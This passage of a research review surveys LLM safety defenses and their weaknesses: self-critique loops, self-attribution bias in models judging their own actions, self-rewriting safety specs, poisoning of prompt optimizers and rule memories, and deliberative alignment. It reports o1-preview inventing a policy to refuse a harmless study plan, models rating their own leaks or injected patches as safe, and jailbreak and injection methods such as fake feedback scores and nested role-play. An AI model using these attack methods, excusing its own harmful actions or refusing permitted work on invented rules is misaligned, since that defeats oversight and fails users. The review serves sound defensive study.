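The method works well when the harmful text looks harmful, and much less well when code or a word game disguises it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the check can catch only what the underlying model recognizes as harmful. They tested standard attacks aimed at the model's answer, not attacks written to sway the check. The experiments on separate judges suggest that attacks on the check would work better.

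The checks take time. The researchers timed the model on harmless summarization jobs and measured how often an attack succeeded when it wrote the first ten tokens of a compliant answer for the model. With one check per answer, Llama took 4,822 seconds on the summaries and the attack succeeded 10% of the time. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state how many checks each prompt needed, which reduced the time to about 4,000 seconds and attack success to 8%. The method uses less memory than a separate guard model, which can double the memory that an 8-billion-parameter model needs.

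The paper gives little evidence on over-refusal. Both small models' scores on summaries, school mathematics and exam questions changed by less than two points, so the checks did not noticeably damage ordinary work. But these tasks seldom sound dangerous, and the paper gives no refusal rate for legitimate questions that sound dangerous. It also warns that the check may misclassify harmless text. Some of the answers it counted as failures were reasonable. For example, one prompt in a set of "malicious" instructions asked how to use tax shelters, and Qwen replied with advice about retirement accounts, much as GPT-4o did.

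### Reviewing an action as its author

A critique loop usually asks the model to critique its draft in the same conversation that produced it. This is convenient, and it saves money because the model can reuse its processing of the earlier text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether using the same conversation also makes the model more lenient.

Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions in up to three formats. In the fresh-context format, the action appeared in the user's first message. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in one reply. The researchers compared ratings of identical actions, so differences in quality could not explain differences in the ratings.

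The main tests covered four kinds of action:

- Models wrote patches for real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench, then rated whether the patches were correct. The benchmark's own tests supplied the right answer.
- Models worked on the same kind of problem, but with planted comments in the code that told them to write something insecure. The researchers kept the cases in which the model had obeyed, and asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
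- Models rated actions in 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- Models handled a company's email in a simulation where they could leak confidential documents, then rated what they had done.

The researchers also ran simpler tests with ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

For code correctness, they used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%.

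Ratings rose more for incorrect patches, where review mattered most, than for correct ones. If the model had instead added a point to every rating, the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

The test with planted comments is closest to the inbox example, because an assistant that has just forwarded the password-reset emails may also have to judge its own action. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the injection when reviewing it as its own work. The model and the patch were the same, and only the patch's place in the conversation differed. Since the researchers kept only cases where the injection had worked, the result is a fivefold rise in the second factor of the joint-failure formula, the chance that the author fails given that the model has failed.

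Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found a milder average effect. Models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

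Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias sometimes weakened after long reasoning, possibly because the reasoning put more distance between the action and the rating.

All of these tasks were short and fairly simple. The experiments don't show how large the bias would be for an agent that had worked for hours or had done something seriously harmful without being prompted to.

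### Why a label is not enough to cause the bias

Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, they said that the patch was the model's own, said that another model had written it, or did not mention an author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. This leniency appeared when the model had actually produced the patch and the conversation presented it as the model's earlier output.

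A sentence about who wrote the patch is only a claim in the user's message, and the patch is still material submitted for review. In the previous-turn format, the patch is part of the model's side of the conversation, which the model was trained to continue coherently. Khullar and colleagues compare this to a person's commitment to a decision already made, but they do not settle on a mechanism. Labels may matter more in other tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias judges in both directions.

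Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers some evidence about the mechanism. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − P(correct answer, mistake in the model's reply) / P(correct answer, mistake in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the position of the mistake made no difference, and 1 means the model never recovered from mistakes in its own reply. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the average was 0.645. In two small models, Tsui found a consistent difference between the internal states that the two positions produced. When he shifted the state toward the one for a user's mistake, the models corrected more of the mistakes in their own replies. So where a text appears in the conversation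 can affect whether a model corrects mistakes that it is able to correct.

The 64.5% figure does not predict how often an explicit critique will fail, because Tsui's models only had to continue their replies and were not asked to review them. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many examples of self-correction, had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues did ask for a review, and found a bias that extra reasoning did not reliably remove. Noticing a mistake while working on an answer may be a different ability from rating a finished answer without bias.

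Because actual authorship matters, ordinary tests can overrate self-review. A developer typically measures how well the reviewer separates a fixed set of good and bad examples, often from another model. When Khullar and colleagues did this for code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats. With the reviewer's own patches, it was 0.89 and 0.92. A developer who relied on the fixed examples would see no reason to avoid those formats and might set the approval threshold too low. Fixed examples can reveal the bias, as they did in the prepared computer-use scenarios, but testing on the model's own live output is safer.

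### What a fresh context leaves in place

The obvious remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the review there. For the inbox assistant, a second call could include the user's request and the proposed forwarding, but not the conversation that led to it. *LLM Self Defense* had already used this setup to judge answers. Khullar and colleagues report in a LessWrong post about their paper that models in a fresh context were hardly more lenient toward their own patches than toward those of other models.

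That result concerns ratings of code, and a related bias can persist when the review moves to a new conversation. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other text with some accuracy, and that self-preference grew as training improved this ability. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer more favorably than a panel of outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. The paper suggests that models favor a familiar style or kind of evidence, a preference that a new conversation would not change.

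Written criteria don't reliably prevent self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in judges that graded answers against explicit checklists, especially when the judge recognized its own output. A constitution is a looser checklist, so critiques based on one are probably susceptible too.

However, part of what looks like favoritism is a lack of knowledge. A judge that gets a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compared the two cases and found that only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Gaps in knowledge are at least as much of a problem for a safety review as favoritism. If a model wrote an insecure patch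 because it can't identify a certain function as unsafe, a second copy of the model won't identify it either, however neutral the prompt.

Tsui's results suggest that this ignorance can account for a large share of errors. Besides planting mistakes, he collected mistakes that models had made themselves on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected. When he presented the same mistakes as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to correct more, since a model can know better and still fail to respond.

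A direct trial of fresh-context review also found a modest benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Scores were low in every format. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh-session score.

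These scores are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context. Separating patches that pass a set of tests from patches that fail may be easier than finding particular errors in a document. More capable reviewers do better than Song's but still miss many errors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a code change and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. It did worst on less severe bugs and on those that required reasoning across distant parts of the code.

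A different reviewer can catch errors that the model's own review misses, though it may miss others. On Qwen 2.5 14B, progressive self-reflection reduced the success rate of CodeChameleon's encrypted requests from 75% to 31%. For comparison, Phan and colleagues tested two small detectors trained to spot jailbreak prompts, and each reduced the rate to 0%. But against DeepInception, a jailbreak that uses the language of authority and hypnosis, one detector let through 64% of attacks, while self-reflection let through 5%. Phan and colleagues did not report how often the detectors blocked harmless prompts, so part of the detectors' success on encrypted requests may come from rejecting anything that looks unusual.

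## Safety instructions that the model rewrites as it runs

In *Constitutional AI* and *Reflect*, people write the principles and the model applies them. *MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) also has a model rewrite the principle after each answer and uses the new wording for the next prompt. A bad rewrite can therefore affect later answers, possibly in other people's conversations.

### The four steps of MetaSC

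Gallego calls the current principle the *specification*, or spec. For the prompt at step t, the system generates four texts:

1. The guarded model reads prompt(t) and writes response(t).
2. The same model reads prompt(t), response(t) and spec(t), and writes critique(t).
3. It reads all of these and writes revision(t).
4. A *meta-critic* reads everything so far and writes the next spec.

In symbols, the last step is

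spec(t+1) ~ p_MC( · | prompt(t), response(t), critique(t), revision(t), spec(t)),

where p_MC is the meta-critic's probability distribution over possible outputs and "~" means that the system draws one of them.

The meta-critic can be the guarded model or a different one. Its instruction always begins by describing the critique and revision as insufficient, even when the revision is good. It then asks for an improved principle in one impersonal sentence, without details of the example. The fixed opening probably keeps the spec changing even when it doesn't need to, much as requests to fix faults led models to edit correct code in *Fixed or Deleted?*.

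In one run, Hermes 3 405B was the guarded model, GPT-4o-mini was the meta-critic, and the spec started as "Safety and harmless." After one prompt, it had become a sentence requiring every response to promote positive dialogue, protect people from harm and discourage illegal or unethical activities. The second rewrite did little more than make the discouragement "unequivocal". By the tenth, responses had to "unequivocally reject any actions that violate laws or pose risks to well-being". Gallego notes that the biggest change came in the first step.

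The paper describes this process as a search for the spec that maximizes

E[R(x, y, z)] − KL(p(z | x, spec) ‖ p(z | x, spec₀)).

Here x is a prompt, y its correct response and z the critique. R is a reward, such as the safety of the final answer. The KL term measures how far critiques under the current spec have moved from those under the starting spec, so subtracting it discourages drift. But the running system computes neither the reward nor the KL term. It calls the meta-critic once and adopts the spec it returns, with no true reward for checking whether the new spec is better and no penalty for drift.

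### What the jailbreak tests measured

Gallego tested the method on 52 harmful requests wrapped in role-play jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers with a fixed system prompt, with critique and revision under fixed instructions, and with two versions of MetaSC.

| Guarded model | Fixed system prompt | Fixed critique | MetaSC, first 10 prompts only | MetaSC throughout |
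|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B | 81 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 38 | 52 | 67 | 81 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 4 | 76 | 83 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 35 | 86 | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 12 | 93 | 98 | 98 |

Mistral 7B gained the most from rewriting, scoring 88%, compared with 35% with fixed critique and 4% with the system prompt. Three of the other models had already scored at least 92% with fixed critique. Rewriting raised their scores by only three to five points, and a single prompt accounts for about two points.

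Stopping the rewriting after ten prompts lowered the scores of five of the six models by three points or less. Together with the large first step in the Hermes run, this suggests that much of the benefit may come from replacing a three-word principle with a full sentence. If so, a developer could write that sentence in advance and avoid the risks of changing it during use. A run that used the final spec from the first prompt would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one. Hermes 3 8B, which gained another 14 points after the tenth prompt, is the best evidence for continued rewriting.

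GPT-4o-mini wrote the spec for all six models, because some of the weaker ones could not follow the meta-critic's instruction. Strictly speaking, then, none of these results comes from a model that wrote its own rules. Gallego also tried two other OpenAI models as meta-critic. With GPT-4o, Mistral 7B rose to 95% but Mixtral fell to 90%. With o1-mini, Mistral 7B fell to 83% and Mixtral stayed at 95%. The choice of meta-critic therefore matters somewhat, though none was best for both models.

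All 52 prompts were attacks, and a refusal counted as safe, so a spec that made the model refuse everything would have scored 100%. Gallego took the attacks from existing collections and did not adapt them to the defense, so the test doesn't show how the meta-critic would respond to a prompt written to influence it.

A second test gives some evidence that the revised answers remain useful. It used 80 questions from BiGGen, a benchmark with a separate grading rubric for each question. The questions covered eight areas, such as honesty, keeping secrets and moral dilemmas, and the spec started as the name of the area. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.17 with a system prompt, 4.26 with fixed critique and 4.46 with MetaSC. A blanket refusal should score badly on several of these tasks, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the gain is small, and each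 area had only ten questions.

### How one user's text can reach the next user's rule

Suppose a company uses one spec for all its customers and an attacker sends prompt(t). The meta-critic reads the attacker's text, along with a response, critique and revision that the text may have influenced. It then writes spec(t+1), which the system uses to critique an answer to someone else. Gallego did not test this kind of attack, so the danger is an inference from the design.

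The attacker's wording would have to survive compression into one general sentence, and topics, at least, can do so. When Mistral Nemo was the guarded model, the first rewrite added a demand for "cybersecurity awareness", presumably because the first prompt was about something like online fraud. The phrase remained after ten rewrites, although the spec was supposed to cover safety in general. In the BiGGen test, a spec for moral beliefs gained a clause about dietary preferences and lost it at the next rewrite. Another spec began as "Knowledge unlearning", the task of disregarding a given concept during a conversation, and became a principle about privacy. It mentioned mental health by the fifth rewrite but no longer did by the tenth.

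No attacker was involved in any of these changes. They show that a prompt can leave a trace in the spec, which later rewrites may or may not remove, but not that an attacker could choose what the trace is.

An attacker who could influence the spec might make it so broad that the model revises harmless answers into refusals. The attacker might instead make the spec favor complete answers over cautious ones, so that a revision could be more harmful than the first response. The joint-failure formula assumes a rule that can only remove permissions, and a spec like this one doesn't fit that assumption.

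Giving each user a separate spec would stop one user's prompts from affecting another's spec, but each user would then start with "Safety and harmless." and have the least protection on their first prompts. A hostile email could still affect the same user's later tasks, because the meta-critic reads the prompt that contains it.

### A system instruction assembled for each request

MetaSC applies its one sentence to every prompt. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) instead uses a growing list of rules and selects from it for each request. Each rule contains a label for an attack method, a description of the method and an instruction to refuse. The description is meant to cover the disguise around a harmful request but not its topic, so that one rule applies to every request in the same disguise.

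The list starts empty. The system handles each prompt as follows:

1. A classifier call gives the prompt a label from the list, "other" if it uses an unfamiliar disguise, or "benign" if it uses none.
2. Unless the prompt is benign, the system retrieves up to two rules with that label. If there are none, a model looks for similar rules, and a keyword search serves as a last resort.
3. Another call reads the prompt and the retrieved rules, and decides whether to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it outright. If no rules apply, the system allows it.
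4. The system assembles an instruction from the standard assistant prompt, the rules and the decision. For an outright refusal, it adds a "safety contract" that fixes the opening sentence, limits the reply to 80 words and forbids operational details. The guarded model answers under this instruction.
5. The same underlying model rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more and the prompt wasn't labeled benign, a reflection call writes a new rule. The system discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

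Hu and Hooi give an example that uses DeepInception, a jailbreak in which the attacker asks for stories inside stories until the characters discuss the harmful task. The guarded model complied with one such request about breaking into computers. The reflection call then wrote a rule against nested role-play that seeks harmful instructions. When a later prompt used the same structure to ask about firearms, the system retrieved the rule and the model refused.

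The tests used AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and four jailbreak methods. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows attack success rates without and with the defense.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 14.6% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted code) | 57.0% → 1.4% | 58.0% → 1.9% | 5.1% → 0.8% |
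| ReNeLLM (innocent-looking tasks) | 27.0% → 1.1% | 20.7% → 0.8% | 28.5% → 0.1% |
| FlipAttack (flipped text) | 30.4% → 0.4% | 45.0% → 0.2% | 10.3% → 0.1% |

These figures include the attacks that got through before the system had learned anything. On Gemini, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 prompts. But each stream contained only one attack method, so a rule learned from an early failure applied to every later prompt. Each time an attacker switched methods, the system would be unprepared for the new one.

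The memory may also contribute less than the table suggests. AegisLLM, an earlier defense that stores nothing between requests, held the same four attacks on Qwen to success rates of 1%, 4%, 2% and 1%. It did better than the rule list on DeepInception and only slightly worse on the other three.

Hu and Hooi removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version against CodeChameleon on Qwen and Llama. Every removal made attacks succeed substantially more often. Without rule selection, the model received the whole list and often failed to refuse. Without the refusal decision, the model received the selected rules as reminders and still complied with jailbreaks. Without reflection, the list never grew and the same attack kept working. The result for reminders shows that a model can read a rule in its prompt and still break it. Even after the system decides to refuse outright, it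 relies on the model to obey the contract, although ordinary code could send a fixed refusal instead.

The defense needs about three times as many model calls as a plain answer and takes 1.43 times as long. It lowered scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by at most 2.3 points. Hu and Hooi also claim in their summary that over-refusal does not increase as the list of rules grows, but their data contradict this. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Qwen refused 3.6% with an empty list and 9.6% with rules from all four attacks. Hu and Hooi blame the classifier for mistaking phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. The errors may start that way, but the classifier's mistakes can trigger a rule only if the list contains one.

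A bad rule in this system should do less damage than a bad MetaSC spec because it mainly affects prompts with a matching label. The weak point is the "benign" label. The classifier reads the attacker's whole prompt, and if it chooses "benign", the system applies no rules and learns nothing from the result. The system also learns nothing if the model fails to recognize that its own answer was harmful. According to the paper, the defense withstood an adaptive attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering rules, but that attack did not try to plant a bad rule in the list.

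### Steering a prompt optimizer

More direct evidence on planting bad instructions comes from *prompt optimizers*, programs that use a language model to improve a system prompt. The optimizer tries the current prompt on a batch of user requests and gets a score for each answer. The language model then reads the requests, answers and scores, and writes a new system prompt. This resembles MetaSC with scores added.

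In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked what an attacker could do without access to the model or the optimizer's code. They considered an attacker who can submit requests, and a more powerful one who can also alter the scores, for example by taking over an outside scoring service.

The researchers used TextGrad as the optimizer, and GPT-4.1 both answered requests and rewrote the prompt. The initial prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. TextGrad ran for 50 rounds, using batches of ten from a set of 100 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. After each rewrite, the researchers measured how often the model complied with 300 other harmful requests. They reported the highest compliance rate from any round, because a developer might stop optimizing at any point.

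| What the optimizer received | Initial attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, with harmfulness scores presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Requests containing fake scores, real scores for helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Requests containing fake scores, real scores for correctness | 8% | 56% |
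| Fake scores as above, but only 10% of requests from HarmBench, real scores for helpfulness | 8% | 18% |
| Requests containing fake scores, with each request inside tags | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to put safety first, even though its only stated goal was helpfulness. This is probably because the helpfulness score also partly rewarded harmlessness. When the score measured correctness instead, which separates helpfulness from harmlessness more clearly, attack success rose by 18 points without anybody tampering with the scores. A developer can therefore cause much of this damage by choosing the wrong score.

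Altering the scores had a much larger effect. When the researchers substituted a harmfulness score but still labeled it helpfulness, attack success rose by 48 points. The most harmful prompt from this run told the model to disregard its internal safety protocols. With Trace, an optimizer with a different design, attack success rose by 45 points.

The fake-score attack is a prompt injection aimed at the optimizer, the model that writes the rules, and it doesn't require control of the scoring. The attacker adds text to each request that looks like the optimizer's own feedback, with a high score on requests likely to produce harm and a low score on the rest. The attacker can find suitable requests just by trying some on the public system. The optimizer reads requests and scores as one text, so it can treat the fake scores as real.

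With mostly harmless traffic, the highest attack success rate was 18%, ten percentage points above the initial rate. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the slight fall in the first row, but that run used only harmful requests. Without a run that used the same mixed traffic but no fake scores, it is hard to tell how much of the rise the attack caused.

They propose placing each request inside tags so that the optimizer can tell where the user's text ends. This reduced the rise from 23 points to 7 and left the helpfulness score intact. But the highest rate was still three times that of the run without fake scores, and the attacker did not adapt to the tags. Someone who can imitate a feedback marker can presumably imitate a closing tag too, unless the program first removes such tags from the request. The researchers also suggest scoring answers with several independent measures and flagging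 large disagreements, but they leave this for future work. The fake scores lowered the real average helpfulness score from 0.61 to 0.57, so an unexplained drop might serve as a warning.

MetaSC has no numerical scores for an attacker to corrupt. The results for harmful requests alone suggest that ordinary jailbreaks might push its spec toward caution, as they appear to have done in Gallego's examples. A prompt with text addressed to the meta-critic is a greater concern, because the meta-critic must also distinguish the user's words from the system's own critique.

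### Whether rewriting removes bad instructions

Repeated rewriting might at least repair a rule that someone has already corrupted. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), a follow-up to *MetaSC*, reports strong results for this idea. The guarded model answers under a flawed specification, explains why its answer is good by that specification, rewrites the specification, and then answers again under the new version.

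In the writing tasks, the flaw was a note in the grading rubric that gave the top score to any text containing a certain irrelevant word. Across five models, 59% of first answers included the word, but only 3.2% did after the rewrite. Only telling the models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%. In the coding tasks, the flaw was a note encouraging the agent to add a needless flourish, such as a closing question, to everything it wrote. The note was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, files that give a coding agent its standing instructions for a project. The rate fell from 69% to zero in a small test with eight runs for each of two models.

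Gallego suggests that exploiting the flaw and then justifying the result helps the model notice the flaw. A simpler explanation for at least some of the effect is that the model may have left the note out of the new rubric, which was for other models to use, because the note was worded as confidential. The notes were labelled internal or private, and the example from the writing tasks was marked as not for release. A rewrite without the preceding answer and critique would have helped to separate these explanations. Gallego acknowledges that the flaws were artificial and that real ones may be harder to detect.

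*CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) tests malicious text designed to survive rewriting. Three organizations use private data to improve a shared system prompt. Each refines the prompt with TextGrad and sends its version to a server, where a model merges them. The attacker controls one of the organizations and runs the optimizer in reverse to find wording that causes subtle mistakes, keeps its priority after merging and resembles the legitimate prompt.

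After three rounds, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, had fallen from 71% to 51% with GPT-4o, from 72% to 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 81% to 18% with Qwen3 32B. The drop was much smaller on one set of competition mathematics problems, where GPT-4o lost three points and Qwen four. Two older attacks, designed for a single prompt, usually did less damage because the rewriting diluted them. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the attack still reduced accuracy when the attacker controlled only one participant in fifteen.

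Four existing detectors, which screened the submitted prompts before the merge, did not reliably solve the problem. With Gemini on PubMedQA, they raised accuracy only to between 28% and 43%. DataSentinel lowered Gemini's score on the mathematics problems from 44% to 27%. In the paper's defense, the server compares the shared prompt with the original task description, then revises it to keep useful instructions and remove unrelated aims. This raised GPT-4o's PubMedQA score to 72%, but Gemini's only to 47%.

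This experiment measured wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, and the attacker submitted prompt text directly, which a MetaSC user can't do. But it shows that rewriting doesn't reliably filter out bad instructions. The bad instruction in Gallego's test stood out from the rest of the rubric, whereas Liao and colleagues made theirs blend in, and it survived repeated rewriting by the other participants.

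### Poisoning a memory of safety rules

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a jailbreak defense that writes its own rules can be poisoned. Its system stores entries in pairs, where one gives conditions for blocking a kind of attack and the other describes similar requests to allow. A model writes each entry after seeing a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart, and ordinary code rejects duplicate or wrongly formatted entries. Qwen3 8B wrote the entries, used them to judge new prompts and was also the guarded model in the main tests, so it was writing its own rules in the strict sense.

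The researchers built a clean memory from 80 harmful prompts and their counterparts, then simulated an attacker who controls the feedback but must go through the normal learning process. When the attacker tried to get harmful requests accepted, a poisoning rate of 20% raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%. When the attacker tried to get harmless requests refused, the same rate raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, while a rate of 10% had no effect. The system rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and a relevance check removed more than a third of those it did retrieve.

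A more powerful attacker could write entries directly into the memory. Attack success still never exceeded 2.5%, because the judge treats entries as background and can disagree with them. But false refusals reached 32.1%, so corrupting the memory worked far better for blocking legitimate use than for letting harm through. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the judge's instructions and writes the "allow" half of an entry to exploit them. That attacker might let more harm through.

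Other results point to over-refusal as the more likely damage. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, the over-broad rule learned from a poisoned episode cut an agent's success on one kind of legitimate task from 100% to 36%. *OEP* (2026) found that misleading experiences did more harm when an agent summarized them as general lessons than when it saw the raw cases. On medical questions, for example, the attack succeeded 52% of the time with summaries and 34% without. A model has to generalize from an incident to turn it into a rule, and it can generalize too far even if every detail of the incident is true.

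Pairing each rule with a harmless counterpart limits over-refusal. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired learning, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm, a similar benchmark for agents. But even with the pairs and without poisoning, false refusals rose as the system learned in 11 of 12 live test streams of attacks that the memory had not yet encountered.

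To counter direct tampering, the researchers gave unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight when the system searched its memory. False refusals returned to about the level without tampering, because the search never retrieved the poisoned entries. The same weight would presumably keep honest but unreviewed entries out of use too. A system with this protection could still write its own rules, but someone would have to review them before they took effect.

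## Rules that a reasoning model states to itself before answering

A developer who doesn't want a model to invent safety rules can give it rules that people have already written and approved. One way is to put the rules in every prompt, but a full safety policy is long. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that including it slows the model down and that the model may still miss the rule it needs. OpenAI instead trains its reasoning models to remember the policy. Before answering, these models write a *chain of thought*, a working text that can run to thousands of words, in which they recall the relevant rules. OpenAI calls this method *deliberative alignment*. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarizes it as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought.

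### Training a model to remember a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons for the method. Earlier models had to respond at once, with no time to think about a borderline request. They also never saw the safety policy itself and had to infer it from large numbers of labeled examples. The new training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
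2. A program gives this model prompts that raise safety issues, with the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor results, and the program deletes the policy from the examples that remain.
3. OpenAI trains the model on these examples. The reasoning in them still refers to the policy, but the prompt no longer contains it, so the model has to learn to supply the content from memory.
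4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and the judge rewards answers that comply with the policy.

BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains that the judge in the last step scores the response, not the reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to write reasoning that only looks good. A model that misquotes the policy but gives an acceptable answer can therefore earn the full reward.

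OpenAI's main example is a request encoded with a simple letter substitution. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the text and finds a question about making payments that the police can't trace. It writes that the user is probably trying to get around the policy by encoding the request, and that it must not help people break the law. It then refuses. In a critique loop, by contrast, the model reasons only after it has written a draft.

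### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 was better at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions. The o1 system card, published two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2024), gives figures for GPT-4o and o1. The table restates these figures as failure rates.

| Failure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 8% |
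| Unsafe answers in toxic conversations from the WildChat collection | 5.5% | 2% |
| Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers to requests that combine text and images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that combine text and images | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 did better than GPT-4o on both kinds of failure, which is unusual. On images, it was slightly less safe but far more useful. Because o1 was also a newer and more capable model, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from remembering the policy.

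The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, wrote that the results were better than he had expected. He also noted that the jailbreaks in the tests were essentially designed for models that don't reason about a policy, and predicted that new ones would target o1's chain of thought. Researchers published such a jailbreak two months after OpenAI announced deliberative alignment.

### The model's own version of the rule

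People wrote OpenAI's policy, so this scheme is less circular than MetaSC, where a model writes the principle too. But when a request arrives, the model still has to decide which part of the policy applies, recall it, interpret it and obey its own conclusion. During training, a program selected the relevant part and a judge with the official text scored the result. Neither is present when the model answers a real user. The self-written rule is the model's recollection of the policy. The model produces it after reading the user's whole prompt, including any jailbreak, and nothing compares it with the official text.

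Reasoning models sometimes recall their rules incorrectly. OpenAI had GPT-4o check 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for signs of deception, and it flagged 180. In 91 of these, o1-preview had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In an example from o1, a user asked for a study plan to go with a university application. The model concluded that writing one would be academic cheating, and refused.

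That is about one case in 1,100, but it doesn't measure how often the model misstates its policy, because the monitor checked for deception and was unlikely to flag an invented rule that allowed too much. The prompts were also synthetic, and few users write prompts like them.

Even a model that can recall the policy may apply it inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang trained small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with a version of deliberative alignment, using reasoning that other models had written with the policy in view. They sampled eight answers to each prompt in three collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, most of the eight answers were safe, an inconsistency that benefits an attacker who can try again.

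The unsafe answers usually came with reasoning too, so its presence didn't separate good answers from bad. Confidence didn't either. Picking the answer the model was most sure of raised attack success by 46% to 87% relative to a single sample. Comparing the trained model's internal state with the original model's worked better. The two states tended to be more similar when the answer was unsafe, as if the original model's behavior had persisted despite the new reasoning. Picking the least similar of the eight answers lowered attack success by 28% to 35%, but it also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on MMLU.

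### Skipping the safety check

In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack a model's reasoning. They divide a chain of thought into a justification phase, in which the model checks whether it may answer, and an execution phase, in which it works out how. They first tried to corrupt the justification phase by adding text to the prompt that imitated the model's reasoning and declared the request compliant. The o1 model compared the claim with its policy and still refused.

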